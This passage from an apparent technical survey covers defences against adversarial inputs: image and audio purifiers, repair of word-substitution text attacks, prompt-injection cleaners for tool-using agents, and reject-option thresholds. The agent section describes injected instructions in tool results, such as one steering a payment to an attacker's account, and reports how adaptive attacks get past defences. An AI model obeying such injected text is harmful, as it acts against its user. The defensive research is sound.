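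With too little noise, however, the model treats the attacker's pattern as part of the picture and preserves it. In *FlowPure*, Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) measured both effects by running DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of noise. The attacks had a budget of 8/255, and the percentages count all test images, including those that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Informed attackers used DiffHammer, an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, on random samples of 512 images.

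| Noising steps | Clean images | Attacker unaware of the purifier | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 0.04% | – |
| 50 | 93.5% | 91.1% | 17.8% |
| 80 | 91.6% | 90.4% | 35.3% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 89.0% | 39.7% |
| 130 | 87.0% | 86.5% | 41.8% |
| 150 | 85.1% | 84.7% | 41.7% |

The right number of noise steps depends on what the defender assumes the attacker knows and on the number of classes. Fifty steps are enough against an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and more noise only does harm. But 50 steps fail to remove most attacks by an informed attacker, against whom accuracy improves up to about 130 steps and then levels off. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of equally small pictures, 100 steps reduced accuracy on clean images from 80.7% to 61.6%.

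Researchers have tried to escape this trade-off by giving the purifier more information about the input. Nguyen and colleagues add far more noise than DiffPure does, then pull the image back towards the version the defence received during denoising. They aim for a random point in a ring around the received image, because a target too close would make the model reproduce the attack, and one too far away might change the class. The pull also has to stop before denoising ends. When they left it on until the end, the model rebuilt the attacker's pattern and accuracy under attack fell almost to zero. *DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) instead guides the denoising with maps of the image's edges, to keep details that the noise would otherwise destroy.

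### Purifiers against attackers who know about them

An adaptive attack on a purifier has to find a change that still works after cleaning. Testing a purifier against such attacks is hard because the attacker needs gradients through the whole chain of denoising steps, which take a lot of memory to compute, and has to average them over many random draws of noise. Many studies therefore approximate the gradients, and a poor approximation makes a defence look stronger than it is.

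DiffPure's published accuracy on CIFAR-10 varies widely with the attack. Nguyen and colleagues list it at 81.5% under an attack with approximate gradients and at 46.8% under one that follows the purifier more closely. Collaert and colleagues measured 40.6% with DiffHammer. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) cites 16.8% for a similar purifier when the attacker also knew the random numbers. Defenders can reasonably keep those numbers secret, so the last figure is probably too pessimistic for most systems.

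Collaert and colleagues' method, FlowPure, has two main forms. The first adds no noise. It trains a network on pairs of attacked and clean images to predict the change that turns the attacked image into the clean one, and then applies that change in ten small steps. Accuracy was 96.0% on clean images, slightly better than with no defence, and 92.2% on images from the kind of attack used in training. Under DiffHammer it fell to 1.2%, because an attacker can follow the gradients of a fixed transformation exactly and so attack the purifier along with the classifier. Attackers unaware of the purifier could also beat this version with a kind of attack it had not been trained on. One standard attack reduced its accuracy to 16.4% when the attack's budget limited the overall length of the change instead of the largest change to any pixel.

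The second form starts from a mixture of 85% image and 15% noise, and adds more noise between the denoising steps. Its accuracy under the DiffHammer attack was 43.1%, the highest of the purifiers in that study, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 6 points. The 43.1% is an average over ten submissions of each attacked image. Only 21.9% of the images received the right label all ten times, so an attacker who can keep trying will usually succeed.

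PurSAMERE, by Hoang and colleagues, is a purifier designed to be harder to attack without using randomness, so it gives the same output every time. It searches near the received image for one that a denoising model can reconstruct well after small disturbances. To avoid isolated points where the model happens to do well, it judges each candidate by the worst reconstruction error in its neighbourhood. The search radius plays the role that noise plays in DiffPure. An attack at 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of at most about 1.74. Raising the search radius from 2 to 3 lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.2% to 85.7% but raised accuracy under adaptive attack from 48.2% to 69.1%.

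The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

| Purifier | Clean images | Adaptive attack | How the attack obtained gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowPure without noise | 96.0% | 1.2% | Through a shortened copy of the purifier |
| FlowPure with noise | 89.6% | 43.1% | Same, averaged over noise |
| NADD | 90.2% | 59.5% | Through the full purifier, averaged over noise |
| PurSAMERE | 85.7% | 69.1% | Approximated, as if cleaning changed nothing |

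The purifiers cannot be ranked by these figures because they faced different attacks. PurSAMERE has the highest accuracy under attack, but its attack used the crudest approximation. Under the same kind of approximation, the noisy FlowPure reached 74.0%, which DiffHammer then reduced to 43.1%. PurSAMERE's accuracy could fall similarly. The 59.5% for NADD may also be too high, because Nguyen and colleagues leave for future work attacks tailored to its pull towards the received image. They also report 71.1% for NADD under AutoAttack, but a defence should be judged by its accuracy under the most damaging attack.

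The leading hardened classifier scores 73.7%, higher than all four purifiers. It is also more accurate on clean images than all of them except the noiseless FlowPure. On ImageNet, NADD scored 44.2% at a budget of 4/255, against 39.1% for the best of the four hardened classifiers it was compared with. NADD takes about a second per image, compared with 47 seconds for the previous best purifier.

Purifiers have an advantage when the defender cannot predict how an attacker will measure the change. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, one hardened classifier correctly labelled 70.7% of attacked CIFAR-10 images when the attack limited the largest pixel change, but only 8.5% when it limited the sum of the changes and 29.0% when it limited their overall length. Their purifier achieved 58.4%, 64.4% and 59.4% against the same three types of attack. A hardened classifier learns to resist the changes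 it sees in training, whereas most purifiers learn what clean images look like.

### Cleaning a voice

Speaker verification compares a recording with a stored sample of someone's voice and accepts the speaker if the two are similar enough. An attacker can add a faint signal to a recording so that the system mistakes one person for another. The usual measure of accuracy is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects genuine speakers. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked a system and raised its equal error rate from 1.25% to 69.35%.

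They first tested the noising and denoising steps of AudioPure, a diffusion purifier for sound. One step of noising and denoising reduced the error rate on attacked recordings to 3.85%, compared with 4.05% for noise alone. Nearly all the protection therefore came from the noise, while the denoising took most of the computing time. More noise again harmed clean inputs. The noise-only version's error rate on genuine recordings rose from 2.8% after one step to 5.7% after three.

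Bai and colleagues then trained a network to choose noise that suits each recording, and tested several purifiers against an attacker with full access to them.

| Purifier | Error rate, unaware attacker | Error rate, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Learned noise, simply added | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Fixed random noise | 3.8% | 41.6% |
| Learned noise, mixed in one step | 4.5% | 11.2% |
| AudioPure | 3.9% | 10.4% |
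| Learned noise, mixed in two steps | 4.1% | 9.4% |

Fixed noise was the best of the five against the unaware attacker and the second worst against the informed one. A test with only unaware attackers would not have revealed this weakness. AudioPure's greater resistance to informed attackers is puzzling, because both purifiers distort the recordings by about the same amount and the first experiment suggested that denoising adds little protection. AudioPure may do better partly because its gradients are harder to follow, in which case a better attack would narrow the gap. Bai and colleagues ran a general-purpose attack through the purifier, and attacks designed for diffusion purifiers have been much more effective on images.

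Recovering the original answer should be easier here than in image classification. The system only accepts or rejects, so reversing a wrong decision always gives the right one. When an image classifier has a thousand possible labels, a correction can change the wrong label without restoring the original.

### The change after cleaning as a suspicion score

A purifier can also serve as a detector, because purifying an input should hardly affect the model's output unless the input is adversarial, in which case it removes the attacker's pattern and the output shifts. Bai and colleagues measured this shift as the difference between the similarity scores before and after purification. They set the threshold so that 1% of clean recordings raised a false alarm, and the various purifiers caught between 93.4% and 96.6% of the attacked recordings.

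Collaert and colleagues use a related score that doesn't require a second classification. Their method, FlowPure, first predicts the direction and distance to move the image, and a large first movement suggests an attack. For a standard gradient attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the scores of clean and attacked images did not overlap, so detection was almost perfect. Carlini and Wagner's attack makes smaller changes, which produced smaller movements, and many of its images scored no higher than clean ones. BEYOND, a detector that compares an image with slightly edited copies of itself, was generally better at detecting this attack.

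A single computation can thus provide both the suspicion score and the proposed label, but they can then both be wrong. When an attack survives cleaning, the output barely changes, so the score is low and the defence keeps the attacker's label. The purifier that only adds learned noise caught 93.4% of attacks designed without knowledge of it, but it had the highest error rate in the adaptive test. The attackers in both detection experiments did not know about the purifier, so the results don't show how many adaptive attacks the scores would catch.

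### Signs that a correction will fail

A defence can measure how far it must push an input to change its label, and a long push is one warning that correction may fail. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Morimoto and colleagues, the average push was 0.03 for LocalSearch, which had the lowest correction accuracy, and less than 0.007 for the other six attacks, all of which the corrector reversed at least 99% of the time. The link was weaker on ImageNet, where two attacks both needed pushes of about 0.008, but correction accuracy was 92% for one and 99% for the other. The study reported averages for whole attacks and did not check whether the push predicts failure for a single image. A long push is still a good reason for caution, because it means that the input is either an adversarial example far from the boundary or a clean input that the detector marked by mistake, and automatic correction is risky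 in both cases.

Competition between the remaining classes is another warning sign. The second attack relies on there being only one plausible alternative to the current label. If two other classes have similar scores when the label changes, that condition fails, and a slightly different perturbation could have produced a different label. The theory and the plotted failures support using this sign, though nobody has measured how well it works.

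If a purifier uses noise, the defence can clean the same input several times and compare the labels. With the noisy FlowPure, 74.6% of clean images were labelled correctly in all ten runs, while average accuracy was 89.6%, so at least some of the errors came from images whose label varied between runs. Under DiffHammer, 21.9% of images were labelled correctly every time, and the rest in only about 27% of runs. A majority vote would confirm many of these wrong labels. Requiring all runs to agree would send the mixed cases to a person, including many clean images, but would miss any attack that produces the same wrong label in every run.

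## Repairing text and removing injected instructions

An image attack can spread its change over thousands of pixels, altering each one too little for anyone to see. A text attack has to replace a whole word or character, which readers can see, so attackers look for replacements that a reader would accept. Most text correctors also swap words, continuing until the classifier no longer gives the attacker's label. Agents built on language models act on what they read, and attacks on them are written as plain instructions. A defence repairs this kind of input by deleting or rewriting the instruction.

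### How word-substitution attacks work

A word-substitution attack usually ranks the words of a text by how much each contributes to the classifier's prediction, then replaces them with synonyms in that order until the label changes. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an attack that changed the headline "US city moves to stop Monkey Parking" to "States city turns to stop Monkey Parking", which changed a classifier's label from business news to science and technology.

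The perturbation budget is a limit on the number of replaced words, and some attacks also check that the sentence stays fluent and keeps roughly the same meaning. Neither guarantees that the original label is still correct, since changing one word can turn praise into criticism. A corrector can also change the meaning this way. In another of Dong and colleagues' examples, a reviewer complained of a "silly, self-indulgent film". The attack changed "self-indulgent" to "indulgent", and the repair changed that to "sumptuous", which many readers would take as a compliment. The classifier still correctly labelled the review negative, perhaps because "silly" remained.

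### RAPID: attacking the text a second time

RAPID, a defence from 2024, repairs text with a second attack, much as the image corrector described earlier does, but runs it only on texts that its detector marks. Yang and Li (2024), in *The Best Defense is Attack*, describe these steps:

1. Before deployment, run three known attacks, called BAE, PWWS and TextFooler, on the training texts. Train one language model on the clean and attacked texts together, with three outputs: a label for clean text, a verdict on whether the text is adversarial, and a label for attacked text. The training loss adds up the errors on all three, plus a penalty on large weights.
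2. For each new text, read the verdict. If the text looks clean, keep the classifier's label.
3. If it looks adversarial, attack it with PWWS, which swaps in synonyms until the label changes. Produce three such candidates.
4. Compare the model's internal representations of the candidates, and score each by its similarity to the other two. Output the label of the candidate with the highest score.

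Yang and Li illustrate this with the sentence "This is the most intriguing exploration of alienation." The attacker replaces "exploration" with "investigation", and the classifier gets the sentiment wrong. RAPID restores the correct label by replacing "intriguing" with "interesting", without finding or removing the attacker's word. The repaired sentence differs from the original by two words, so a reviewer should not mistake it for what the author wrote. When Yang and Li asked ChatGPT to judge samples of 100 repaired texts, it rated between 68 and 82 of them unnatural.

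The similarity score in step 4 helps RAPID choose among the candidates. Without it, the share of detected texts that RAPID repaired fell by up to 4.4 percentage points. But RAPID never declines a text because of a low score, so it returns a label for every text it detects.

### Detected texts and all attacked texts

Yang and Li evaluate RAPID with five measures:

- Natural accuracy is the share of untouched test texts that the classifier labels correctly.
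- Attack accuracy is the same share after the attack has replaced every text it can with a successful adversarial example. Texts that the attack failed to flip stay in the set unaltered.
- Detection accuracy is the share of adversarial examples that the detector catches.
- Defence accuracy is the share of adversarial examples that get their original label back. The formula appears to count all of them, but Yang and Li's discussion counts only those that the detector caught.
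- Repaired accuracy is the share of correct labels in the whole attacked set after RAPID has run.

The classifier in the tests was BERT, a widely used language model. AG News sorts articles into four topics and Yahoo! sorts texts into ten, while SST2 (film reviews) and Amazon (product reviews) have a positive and a negative class. The table shows five of the twelve combinations of dataset and attack. Its fourth column is the product of the two before it and estimates the share of all adversarial examples that were restored to their original label.

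| Dataset and attack | Detected | Repaired, of those detected | Repaired, of all adversarial examples | Whole set: attacked → repaired | Whole set: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, PWWS | 90.1% | 95.9% | 86.4% | 32.1% → 92.4% | 94.3% |
| AG News, BAE | 57.6% | 96.3% | 55.4% | 74.8% → 93.6% | 94.3% |
| Yahoo!, PWWS | 87.3% | 92.5% | 80.8% | 5.7% → 69.4% | 76.5% |
| SST2, BAE | 79.0% | 99.3% | 78.4% | 35.2% → 89.8% | 91.7% |
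| Amazon, PWWS | 97.3% | 99.99% | 97.3% | 15.6% → 94.4% | 94.2% |

RAPID repaired between 92% and almost 100% of the detected texts in all twelve combinations. That range excludes the examples the detector missed, which never reach the corrector. On AG News, the detector missed 42% of the BAE examples, so a 96% repair rate on detected texts means that about 55% of all the BAE examples were repaired. For Yahoo!, the whole-set figure is lower than the detection rate multiplied by the repair rate, mainly because the classifier mislabels almost a quarter of Yahoo! texts even without an attack, and restoring its usual answer does not correct those.

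The whole-set figures are nevertheless higher than should be possible given the detection rates. If only 55% of the BAE examples on AG News had regained their correct labels, accuracy on the attacked set would have risen from 74.8% to at most 89%, but Yang and Li report 93.6%. They may have measured detection on a wider set that included failed attacks, which need no repair. Whatever the reason, the fourth column is a cautious estimate, and repaired accuracy is the better guide to what a user would experience.

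Near-perfect repair on the review datasets is also less impressive because they have only two classes. As in speaker verification, any change to a wrong label produces the right one. False alarms on correctly labelled reviews replace right labels with wrong ones, which is tolerable only because RAPID's detector flags about 2% of clean texts. Yahoo! is a harder test because each text has nine possible wrong labels, and RAPID still repaired at least 92% of the detected texts there.

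### Attacks that RAPID had not seen

The detector was trained on three attacks, and its performance against others varied. It did worst against CLARE, an attack that rewrites words to suit their context, catching 60% to 65% of the examples. Against CLARE, accuracy after repair was only 52% to 65%, depending on the dataset.

Yang and Li also ran an adaptive test, using a method from image research that averages an attack over a defence's random choices. Accuracy after repair mostly fell by 1 to 7 points, for example from 92.4% to 85.8% for PWWS on AG News. This is weak evidence of robustness. Yang and Li call the experiment simple and say that adaptive attacks on text were still at an early stage. One result is also hard to believe, because the reported accuracy on attacked Yahoo! texts is 87.6%, well above the classifier's 76.5% on clean ones.

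### Letting reworded copies vote

An older approach classifies many slightly reworded copies of a suspicious text and gives the text the most common label. Dong and colleagues built what they describe as the first system for repairing adversarial texts on this principle. Their detector runs two different classifiers and flags a text if the classifiers' labels disagree or their confidence scores differ by more than a threshold. The corrector then makes reworded copies of the flagged text by replacing words with synonyms or by translating it into another language and back. It discards any copy that the detector also flags and counts the labels of the rest.

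The corrector accepts a label only if its share of the votes is above a required level, set at around 80%, rather than a bare majority. It keeps drawing copies until a statistical test gives enough evidence that the share is above or below that level. For the headline about parking, with very strict error limits, it accepted "business" after 627 attempts. If the copies run out before any label qualifies, the method returns no label. A defence could then flag the text and show the reviewer how the votes were split.

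The vote can often fall short of the required share. When Dong and colleagues replaced random words in adversarial texts, an average of 72% of the copies had the original label, a clear majority but below that share. Translating the texts instead raised the average to 85%. Random replacement restored the label of about 53% of texts, compared with 77% for translation.

Repair rates for text also depend on whether they are measured over all attacked texts or only the detected ones. For short film reviews attacked by paraphrasing, one of the detectors caught 68% of the adversarial texts, yet the reported "overall" repair rate is 76%. The 76% must therefore refer to detected texts, which means that about 52% of all the attacked reviews got their correct label back.

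The detector also marked many clean texts as attacked. In a test with equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, 21% to 26% of the texts it marked were clean, which works out to between 22% and 29% of all clean texts. Most of these false alarms did no harm, because a vote, unlike RAPID's second attack, can confirm the classifier's first answer. In a sample of 1,000 falsely marked news texts, 81% to 85% had the right label after the vote.

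In Yang and Li's comparison, RAPID was more accurate than RS&V, a voting method that Xiaosen Wang, Yifeng Xiong and Kun He published in 2022. RS&V makes many copies of a text, replaces random words in each with synonyms, and adds up the classifier's scores. Against PWWS, RS&V reached a repaired accuracy of 84% on AG News but only 39% on SST2, where RAPID reached 90%. Yang and Li attribute the errors to the random choice of words, which often leaves the attack intact. They ran RS&V themselves, and its inventors might have tuned it better, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 51 points. An RS&V-style vote would still be useful for checking RAPID's label, because a narrow margin would be a reason to flag a text that RAPID would otherwise relabel without warning.

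### The user's task in place of the original label

A language-model agent carries out a user's request by calling tools, for example to read email or make payments. Some of the text these tools return comes from strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, document or message so that the agent carries it out with the user's authority.

When an attack injects instructions into an agent's input, the user's intended task takes the place of the original class label, and the correct outcome is that the agent completes it. A defence corrects the input if it neutralises the injected instruction and the agent then finishes the task. It misses the attack if the agent does what the attacker wanted, and it makes a wrong correction if it removes something the task needed. It flags the input by halting the agent or refusing an action.

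Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines 97 user tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and chat systems with a range of attackers' goals. They report the attack success rate and the share of user tasks completed, which measures how useful the agent remains.

The simplest repair is to delete the injected instructions. In *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a general-purpose language model checks each tool result for injected instructions and quotes any it finds. A program then deletes the quoted passage, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation, and the agent continues. With GPT-4.1 as the checker, the false alarm rate was 0.56% and the miss rate was 0.13%. None of the attacker's goals succeeded under any of four standard attacks. Without a defence, 54.5% succeeded under at least one of them.

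Deleting injected text with PromptArmor also raised the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 64.3% to 72.0%, because the agent was no longer diverted to the attacker's task. With a detector called Deberta, which had a false alarm rate of 28%, the agent completed only 29.7%. PromptArmor's performance depends heavily on the model that does the checking. With the older GPT-3.5, it missed 15.7% of the contaminated results, and 6.8% of the attacks succeeded.

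### Rewriting, checking and halting

PromptArmor has no second check, so if the checker overlooks an instruction, the agent reads it. Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense*, argue that a single classifier is too thin a barrier. Their method, SIC, rewrites every tool result before trying to judge it:

1. Add a harmless dummy instruction, such as one to clean the windows, to the text that the tool returned.
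2. Have a language model replace every instruction in the text with a placeholder. Repeat this a fixed number of times if desired.
3. Look for the dummy instruction. If it has survived, something in the text probably stopped the rewriter from doing its job, so halt.
4. Ask a classifier whether any instructions remain, in the text as a whole and optionally in each part of it. If so, halt.
5. Otherwise, remove the placeholders and pass the text to the agent.

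Like a known signal that an engineer sends down a line to test it, the dummy instruction gives the defence evidence about the repair itself that RAPID lacks. Walter and colleagues also tried deleting instructions or rephrasing them as statements. All three versions stopped every standard attack, but placeholders left the agent most useful. Rephrasing was worst, because it sometimes left enough of the instruction to trigger the classifier and sometimes obscured the user's task.

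The table compares SIC with four detectors, each protecting an agent that runs on GPT-4o. The standard attack disguises the injected text as an important message from the user. In the adaptive attack, which ran on a subset of AgentDojo, a language model repeatedly revised the injected text for each case. This attack succeeded 75% of the time against an undefended agent.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, standard attack | Attack success, standard | Attack success, adaptive |
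|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIC | 55.7% | 50.7% | 0% | 15% |
| MELON | 70.1% | 23.5% | 0.4% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 46.4% | 16.2% | 3.7% | 49% |
| Protect AI's detector | 41.2% | 21.5% | 6.3% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 79.4% | 33.7% | 26.0% | 75% |

MELON re-runs the agent without the user's task to see whether it still takes the same actions. Its attack success rate was 0.4% under a standard attack but 71% under a stronger one, which shows how little a standard attack can reveal about a defence's weaknesses. SIC did far better, but attacks still succeeded about one time in seven, which is too often for an agent that can send money. Most of the successful texts influenced the agent without being phrased as commands, so neither the rewriter nor the classifier treated them as instructions.

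PromptArmor's own adaptive test gave a much lower figure. Shi and colleagues used an automated search for attack templates that worked against the defended agent, and 0.34% of the attacks succeeded. But the search may have been too weak. The templates it found succeeded only 37% of the time even against an undefended agent, compared with 70% for templates tuned to that agent. The two adaptive tests are too different to justify ranking PromptArmor above SIC.

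It is harder to tell how often SIC halts, because Walter and colleagues exclude attacks that merely stop the agent and give no halt rate in their main results. Their discussion of how much computing SIC needs suggests that attacked inputs usually stop at the first full-text check. Yet the agent completed almost as many tasks under attack as without one, so either halts were uncommon in that test or the agent could often finish without the blocked text. The difference matters to anyone staffing a review queue, so future tests should count halts separately from tasks that fail for other reasons.

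### Instructions that the task needs

SIC's biggest drawback is its effect on clean inputs. With no attack, the agent completed 54 of the 97 tasks under SIC and 77 under PromptGuard. Most of SIC's false alarms came from polite, instruction-like phrases such as "Please note that" and from tool results that legitimately contain instructions. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the agent needs the bill's request for payment. Walter and colleagues found that softening "Please pay the amount" to "Payment can be made" caused some models to fail.

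Unlike a halt, this kind of wrong correction is invisible to the user. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) calls such losses silent failures, because a defence that applies the same rule to every task can remove legitimate content without warning. An agent that summarises a safety manual might omit the safety instructions, and measures of attack success would not detect the loss.

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this problem in *No More, No Less*. They took 89 tasks for agents that work through a command line and moved a necessary detail from the user's request into a file or program output that the agent would come across. They then placed an irrelevant instruction beside it. Six defences against prompt injection made the agents follow the irrelevant instruction less often, but mostly by suppressing the necessary detail as well.

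The benchmark also showed that a model can make the distinction without a separate defence. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 77% of the tasks that it could do with full instructions and in which it had seen the necessary detail. It ignored 94% of the irrelevant instructions. GPT-5.5 completed 85% of tasks by the same measure but ignored only 27% of the irrelevant instructions. These instructions were harmless distractions, and an attacker would try harder to make malicious ones look relevant.

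Some cleaners therefore take the task into account. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, measure whether each sentence supports or contradicts the user's request and the other sentences. They delete sentences that stray from the task, along with others closely connected to them, and report attack success near zero. *CausalArmor* (2026) acts only when the agent proposes an action that untrusted text seems to have caused. It cleans only that text, using the user's request and the proposed action as context, and hides the agent's earlier reasoning, which may already follow the attacker's plan. For a text classifier, cleaning the input is enough because there is no earlier reasoning to hide.

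### Checking the action as well as the text

*DefenseComposer* (2026) describes how a cleaner may delete evidence that a later check needs to approve a legitimate action. Markers that another defence inserts into the text can also corrupt an identifier that the next tool requires. SPILLWAY (Lim, Chang and Lee, November 2026) avoids part of this problem by recording trusted addresses and account names from the original tool results before it cleans anything.

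SPILLWAY removes suspected instructions with fixed rules, keeps a copy of what it removed, and separately checks where each action would send data or money. It allows a destination if the user named it or if a tool returned it in a dedicated field, such as the sender field of an email. It does not allow an address that appears only in the body of a message. If the check blocks an action, SPILLWAY prompts the agent to retry with details from the user's task, so one blocked action need not end the job.

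A language model judge can approve some refused actions if they match what the user asked for, but it never reviews an action whose destination appears in the removed text. In one test, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill, and the judge approved a transfer to the attacker's account when the cleaner was off. When the cleaner was on, it removed text containing the account number, so the judge could not approve the transfer. The defence thus used the deleted text as evidence against a later action, which PromptArmor and SIC do not do.

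The standard attack never succeeded against SPILLWAY with any of three language models in any of AgentDojo's four settings. This is partly by design, because one of the cleaning rules looks for the template that this attack uses. The check on destinations is more convincing, since an attacker cannot make an address trusted by rewording the message. Attacks generated by a model trained for the purpose succeeded 0.6% of the time on average, but Lim and colleagues replayed these attacks without letting the attacker adapt to SPILLWAY. The destination check also cannot stop an injection that changes the contents of a payment or email to a legitimate recipient, and only someone who knows what the user wanted could tell that those contents are wrong.

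## Scores and thresholds that choose between keeping, correcting and flagging

RAPID overwrites the label of every text that its detector marks, and most image purifiers replace every input. Neither design includes a step to decide whether to trust the corrected label over the model's original one or let a person choose. A decision rule from 1970 gives the best action if the defender knows three numbers, but two of them are probabilities that the defender can only estimate from scores, which an attacker can influence.

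### Chow's rule with two candidate labels

Let *p* be the probability that the model's label is right and *q* the probability that the corrected label is right. Let *c* be the expected loss from a review, on a scale where a wrong automatic answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0. The value of *c* accounts for the reviewer's time and the chance that the reviewer is wrong. The expected loss is then 1 − *p* for keeping the model's label, 1 − *q* for correcting it, and *c* for flagging the input.

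The defence should take the action with the lowest expected loss. Correcting has a lower expected loss than keeping when *q* is larger than *p*, and flagging has the lowest of the three when *c* is smaller than both 1 − *p* and 1 − *q*. So the defence should flag the input if the larger of *p* and *q* is below 1 − *c*, and otherwise output the more probable label.

This is Chow's rule, applied to two candidate labels. C. K. Chow published it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for systems that choose among classes and may decline to answer. Such a system does best if it declines whenever the probability of its most probable class is below a fixed threshold. Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting Under Future Uncertainty*, give the threshold as 1 − *c*, where *c* is the penalty for a review relative to that for an error, and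 require *c* to be below 0.5. With two classes, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the system would never request a review if reviews were penalised more than half as much as errors.

With *c* = 0.05, a label needs a probability of at least 0.95 to go out automatically. The table works through three inputs.

| Input | *p* | *q* | Cost of keeping | Cost of correcting | Cost of flagging | Action |
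|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.05 | Keep |
| B | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.05 | Correct |
| C | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.05 | Flag |

For input C, the corrected label is far more likely to be right than the model's, but it would still be wrong 35% of the time, which costs seven times as much as a review.

Two different labels cannot both be right, so *p* and *q* add up to at most 1. The defence may overwrite the model's label only when *q* is at least 0.95, and *p* is then at most 0.05. The defence therefore has to be nearly certain that the model's label is wrong. Any input with *p* between 0.05 and 0.95 goes to a person, whatever other label the corrector proposes. If the corrector returns the model's own label, *p* and *q* are the same number, and the agreement may be a reason to raise it.

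The rule treats all errors alike, but a defender may consider some worse than others. Suppose a wrong correction is twice as bad as a miss, perhaps because the operator is liable for mistakes that the defence creates. The expected loss from correcting becomes 2(1 − *q*), the threshold for *q* rises to 0.975, and the defence sends input B to review.

### A suspicion threshold and a trust threshold

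A defence can apply the rule without knowing *p* and *q* exactly. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if *c* is 0.2, it is enough to know that a probability exceeds 0.8. Whether it is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference to the decision. Scores that rise or fall with the two probabilities will therefore do, provided that the thresholds are in the right places. This leads to two gates:

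1. The detector scores the input. If the score is below the suspicion threshold, the defence keeps the model's label and never runs the corrector. This stands in for the test that *p* is at least 1 − *c*.
2. For the remaining inputs, the corrector proposes a label along with a trust score, such as the label's share of the vote among reworded copies of a text. If the score is above the trust threshold, the defence outputs the label. This stands in for the test that *q* is at least 1 − *c*. Otherwise, it flags the input.

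Some defences correct every input their detector marks, instead of sending some to human review. Suppose that one input in a hundred is a successful adversarial example, and that the detector marks 5% of clean inputs and 40% of adversarial ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, it marks 495 clean ones and 40 adversarial ones. Unless the model had already misclassified most of those 495, its original label for a marked input is more likely to be right than a changed one. A corrector that always changes the label would do far more harm than good in this case.

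Chow's rule is optimal only when it uses the true probabilities. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, note that the classical derivation assumes complete knowledge of the distribution of inputs and labels, whereas a real model has learned from a limited sample. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the probability estimates contain errors, a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off, and a separate threshold for each class does better. It tests this on remote-sensing images. Some adversarial-example detectors also use per-class thresholds.

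### Setting the suspicion threshold from clean inputs

Since *p* is unknown, defenders usually start from the false alarm rate they can tolerate. They score a set of clean inputs not used to build the detector, sort the scores, and place the threshold near the top. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which describes a detector based on inconsistencies between a network's layers, gives the exact rule. For *n* clean scores and a target false alarm rate α, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 clean inputs and a target of 5%, *k* is 950.

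To prove this, suppose a new clean input arrives and its score is ranked with the other 999. If nothing sets the new input apart from the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top 50, which has a probability of 5%. Ties can only lower this probability. This holds regardless of how the scores are distributed or how good the detector is.

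This is a simple case of conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn the ranks of past scores into guarantees about new ones. It assumes only exchangeability, which *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) describes as every ordering of the examples being equally probable. Independent draws from a single source meet it. The condition fails if new clean inputs differ from the old ones, for instance because they come from a different camera, or if someone tampers with the calibration set.

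Some detectors report the rank itself. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) adds 1 to the number of clean scores at least as high as the new one, then divides by *n* + 1. The result is called a conformal p-value. A small p-value means that few clean inputs looked as suspicious as the new one. It is neither the *p* in Chow's rule nor the probability that the input is clean. A defender can assign a different action to each range of p-values. The paper's email screening system clears a message if its p-value is above 0.10, sends it to an analyst if the value is between 0.01 and 0.10, sends it to a specialist if the value is between 0.005 and 0.01, and blocks it automatically if the value is 0.005 or less. At most 10% of legitimate messages should then be reviewed or blocked, and at most 0.5% should be blocked.

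These figures are averages over all the calibration sets a defender might have collected. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) notes that the target may not hold for the particular set in use. With 999 clean inputs and a target of 5%, the actual false alarm rate would be between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets, and would exceed the target for about half of all sets.

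A stricter rule limits the chance of exceeding the target. *VoteAlign* (2026), a detector built on the image model CLIP, uses the smallest *k* for which

Σ C(*n*, *i*) (1 − α)^*i* α^(*n* − *i*) ≤ δ,

where the sum runs from *i* = *k* to *n*, C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*, and δ is the acceptable chance that the false alarm rate is above α. For 999 inputs, a target of 5% and δ = 5%, *k* rises from 950 to 961. The average false alarm rate falls to 3.9%, and the higher threshold lets more attacks through.

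### Coarse scores and unfamiliar inputs

Bista and colleagues compared two ways of setting a threshold, with a target false alarm rate of 1%, in a test on nearly 40,000 emails. One was the usual method of tuning the threshold on a validation set, and the other was conformal calibration on 2,000 legitimate emails. The unwanted messages were ordinary phishing and spam rather than adversarial examples, but the problem of where to set the threshold is the same.

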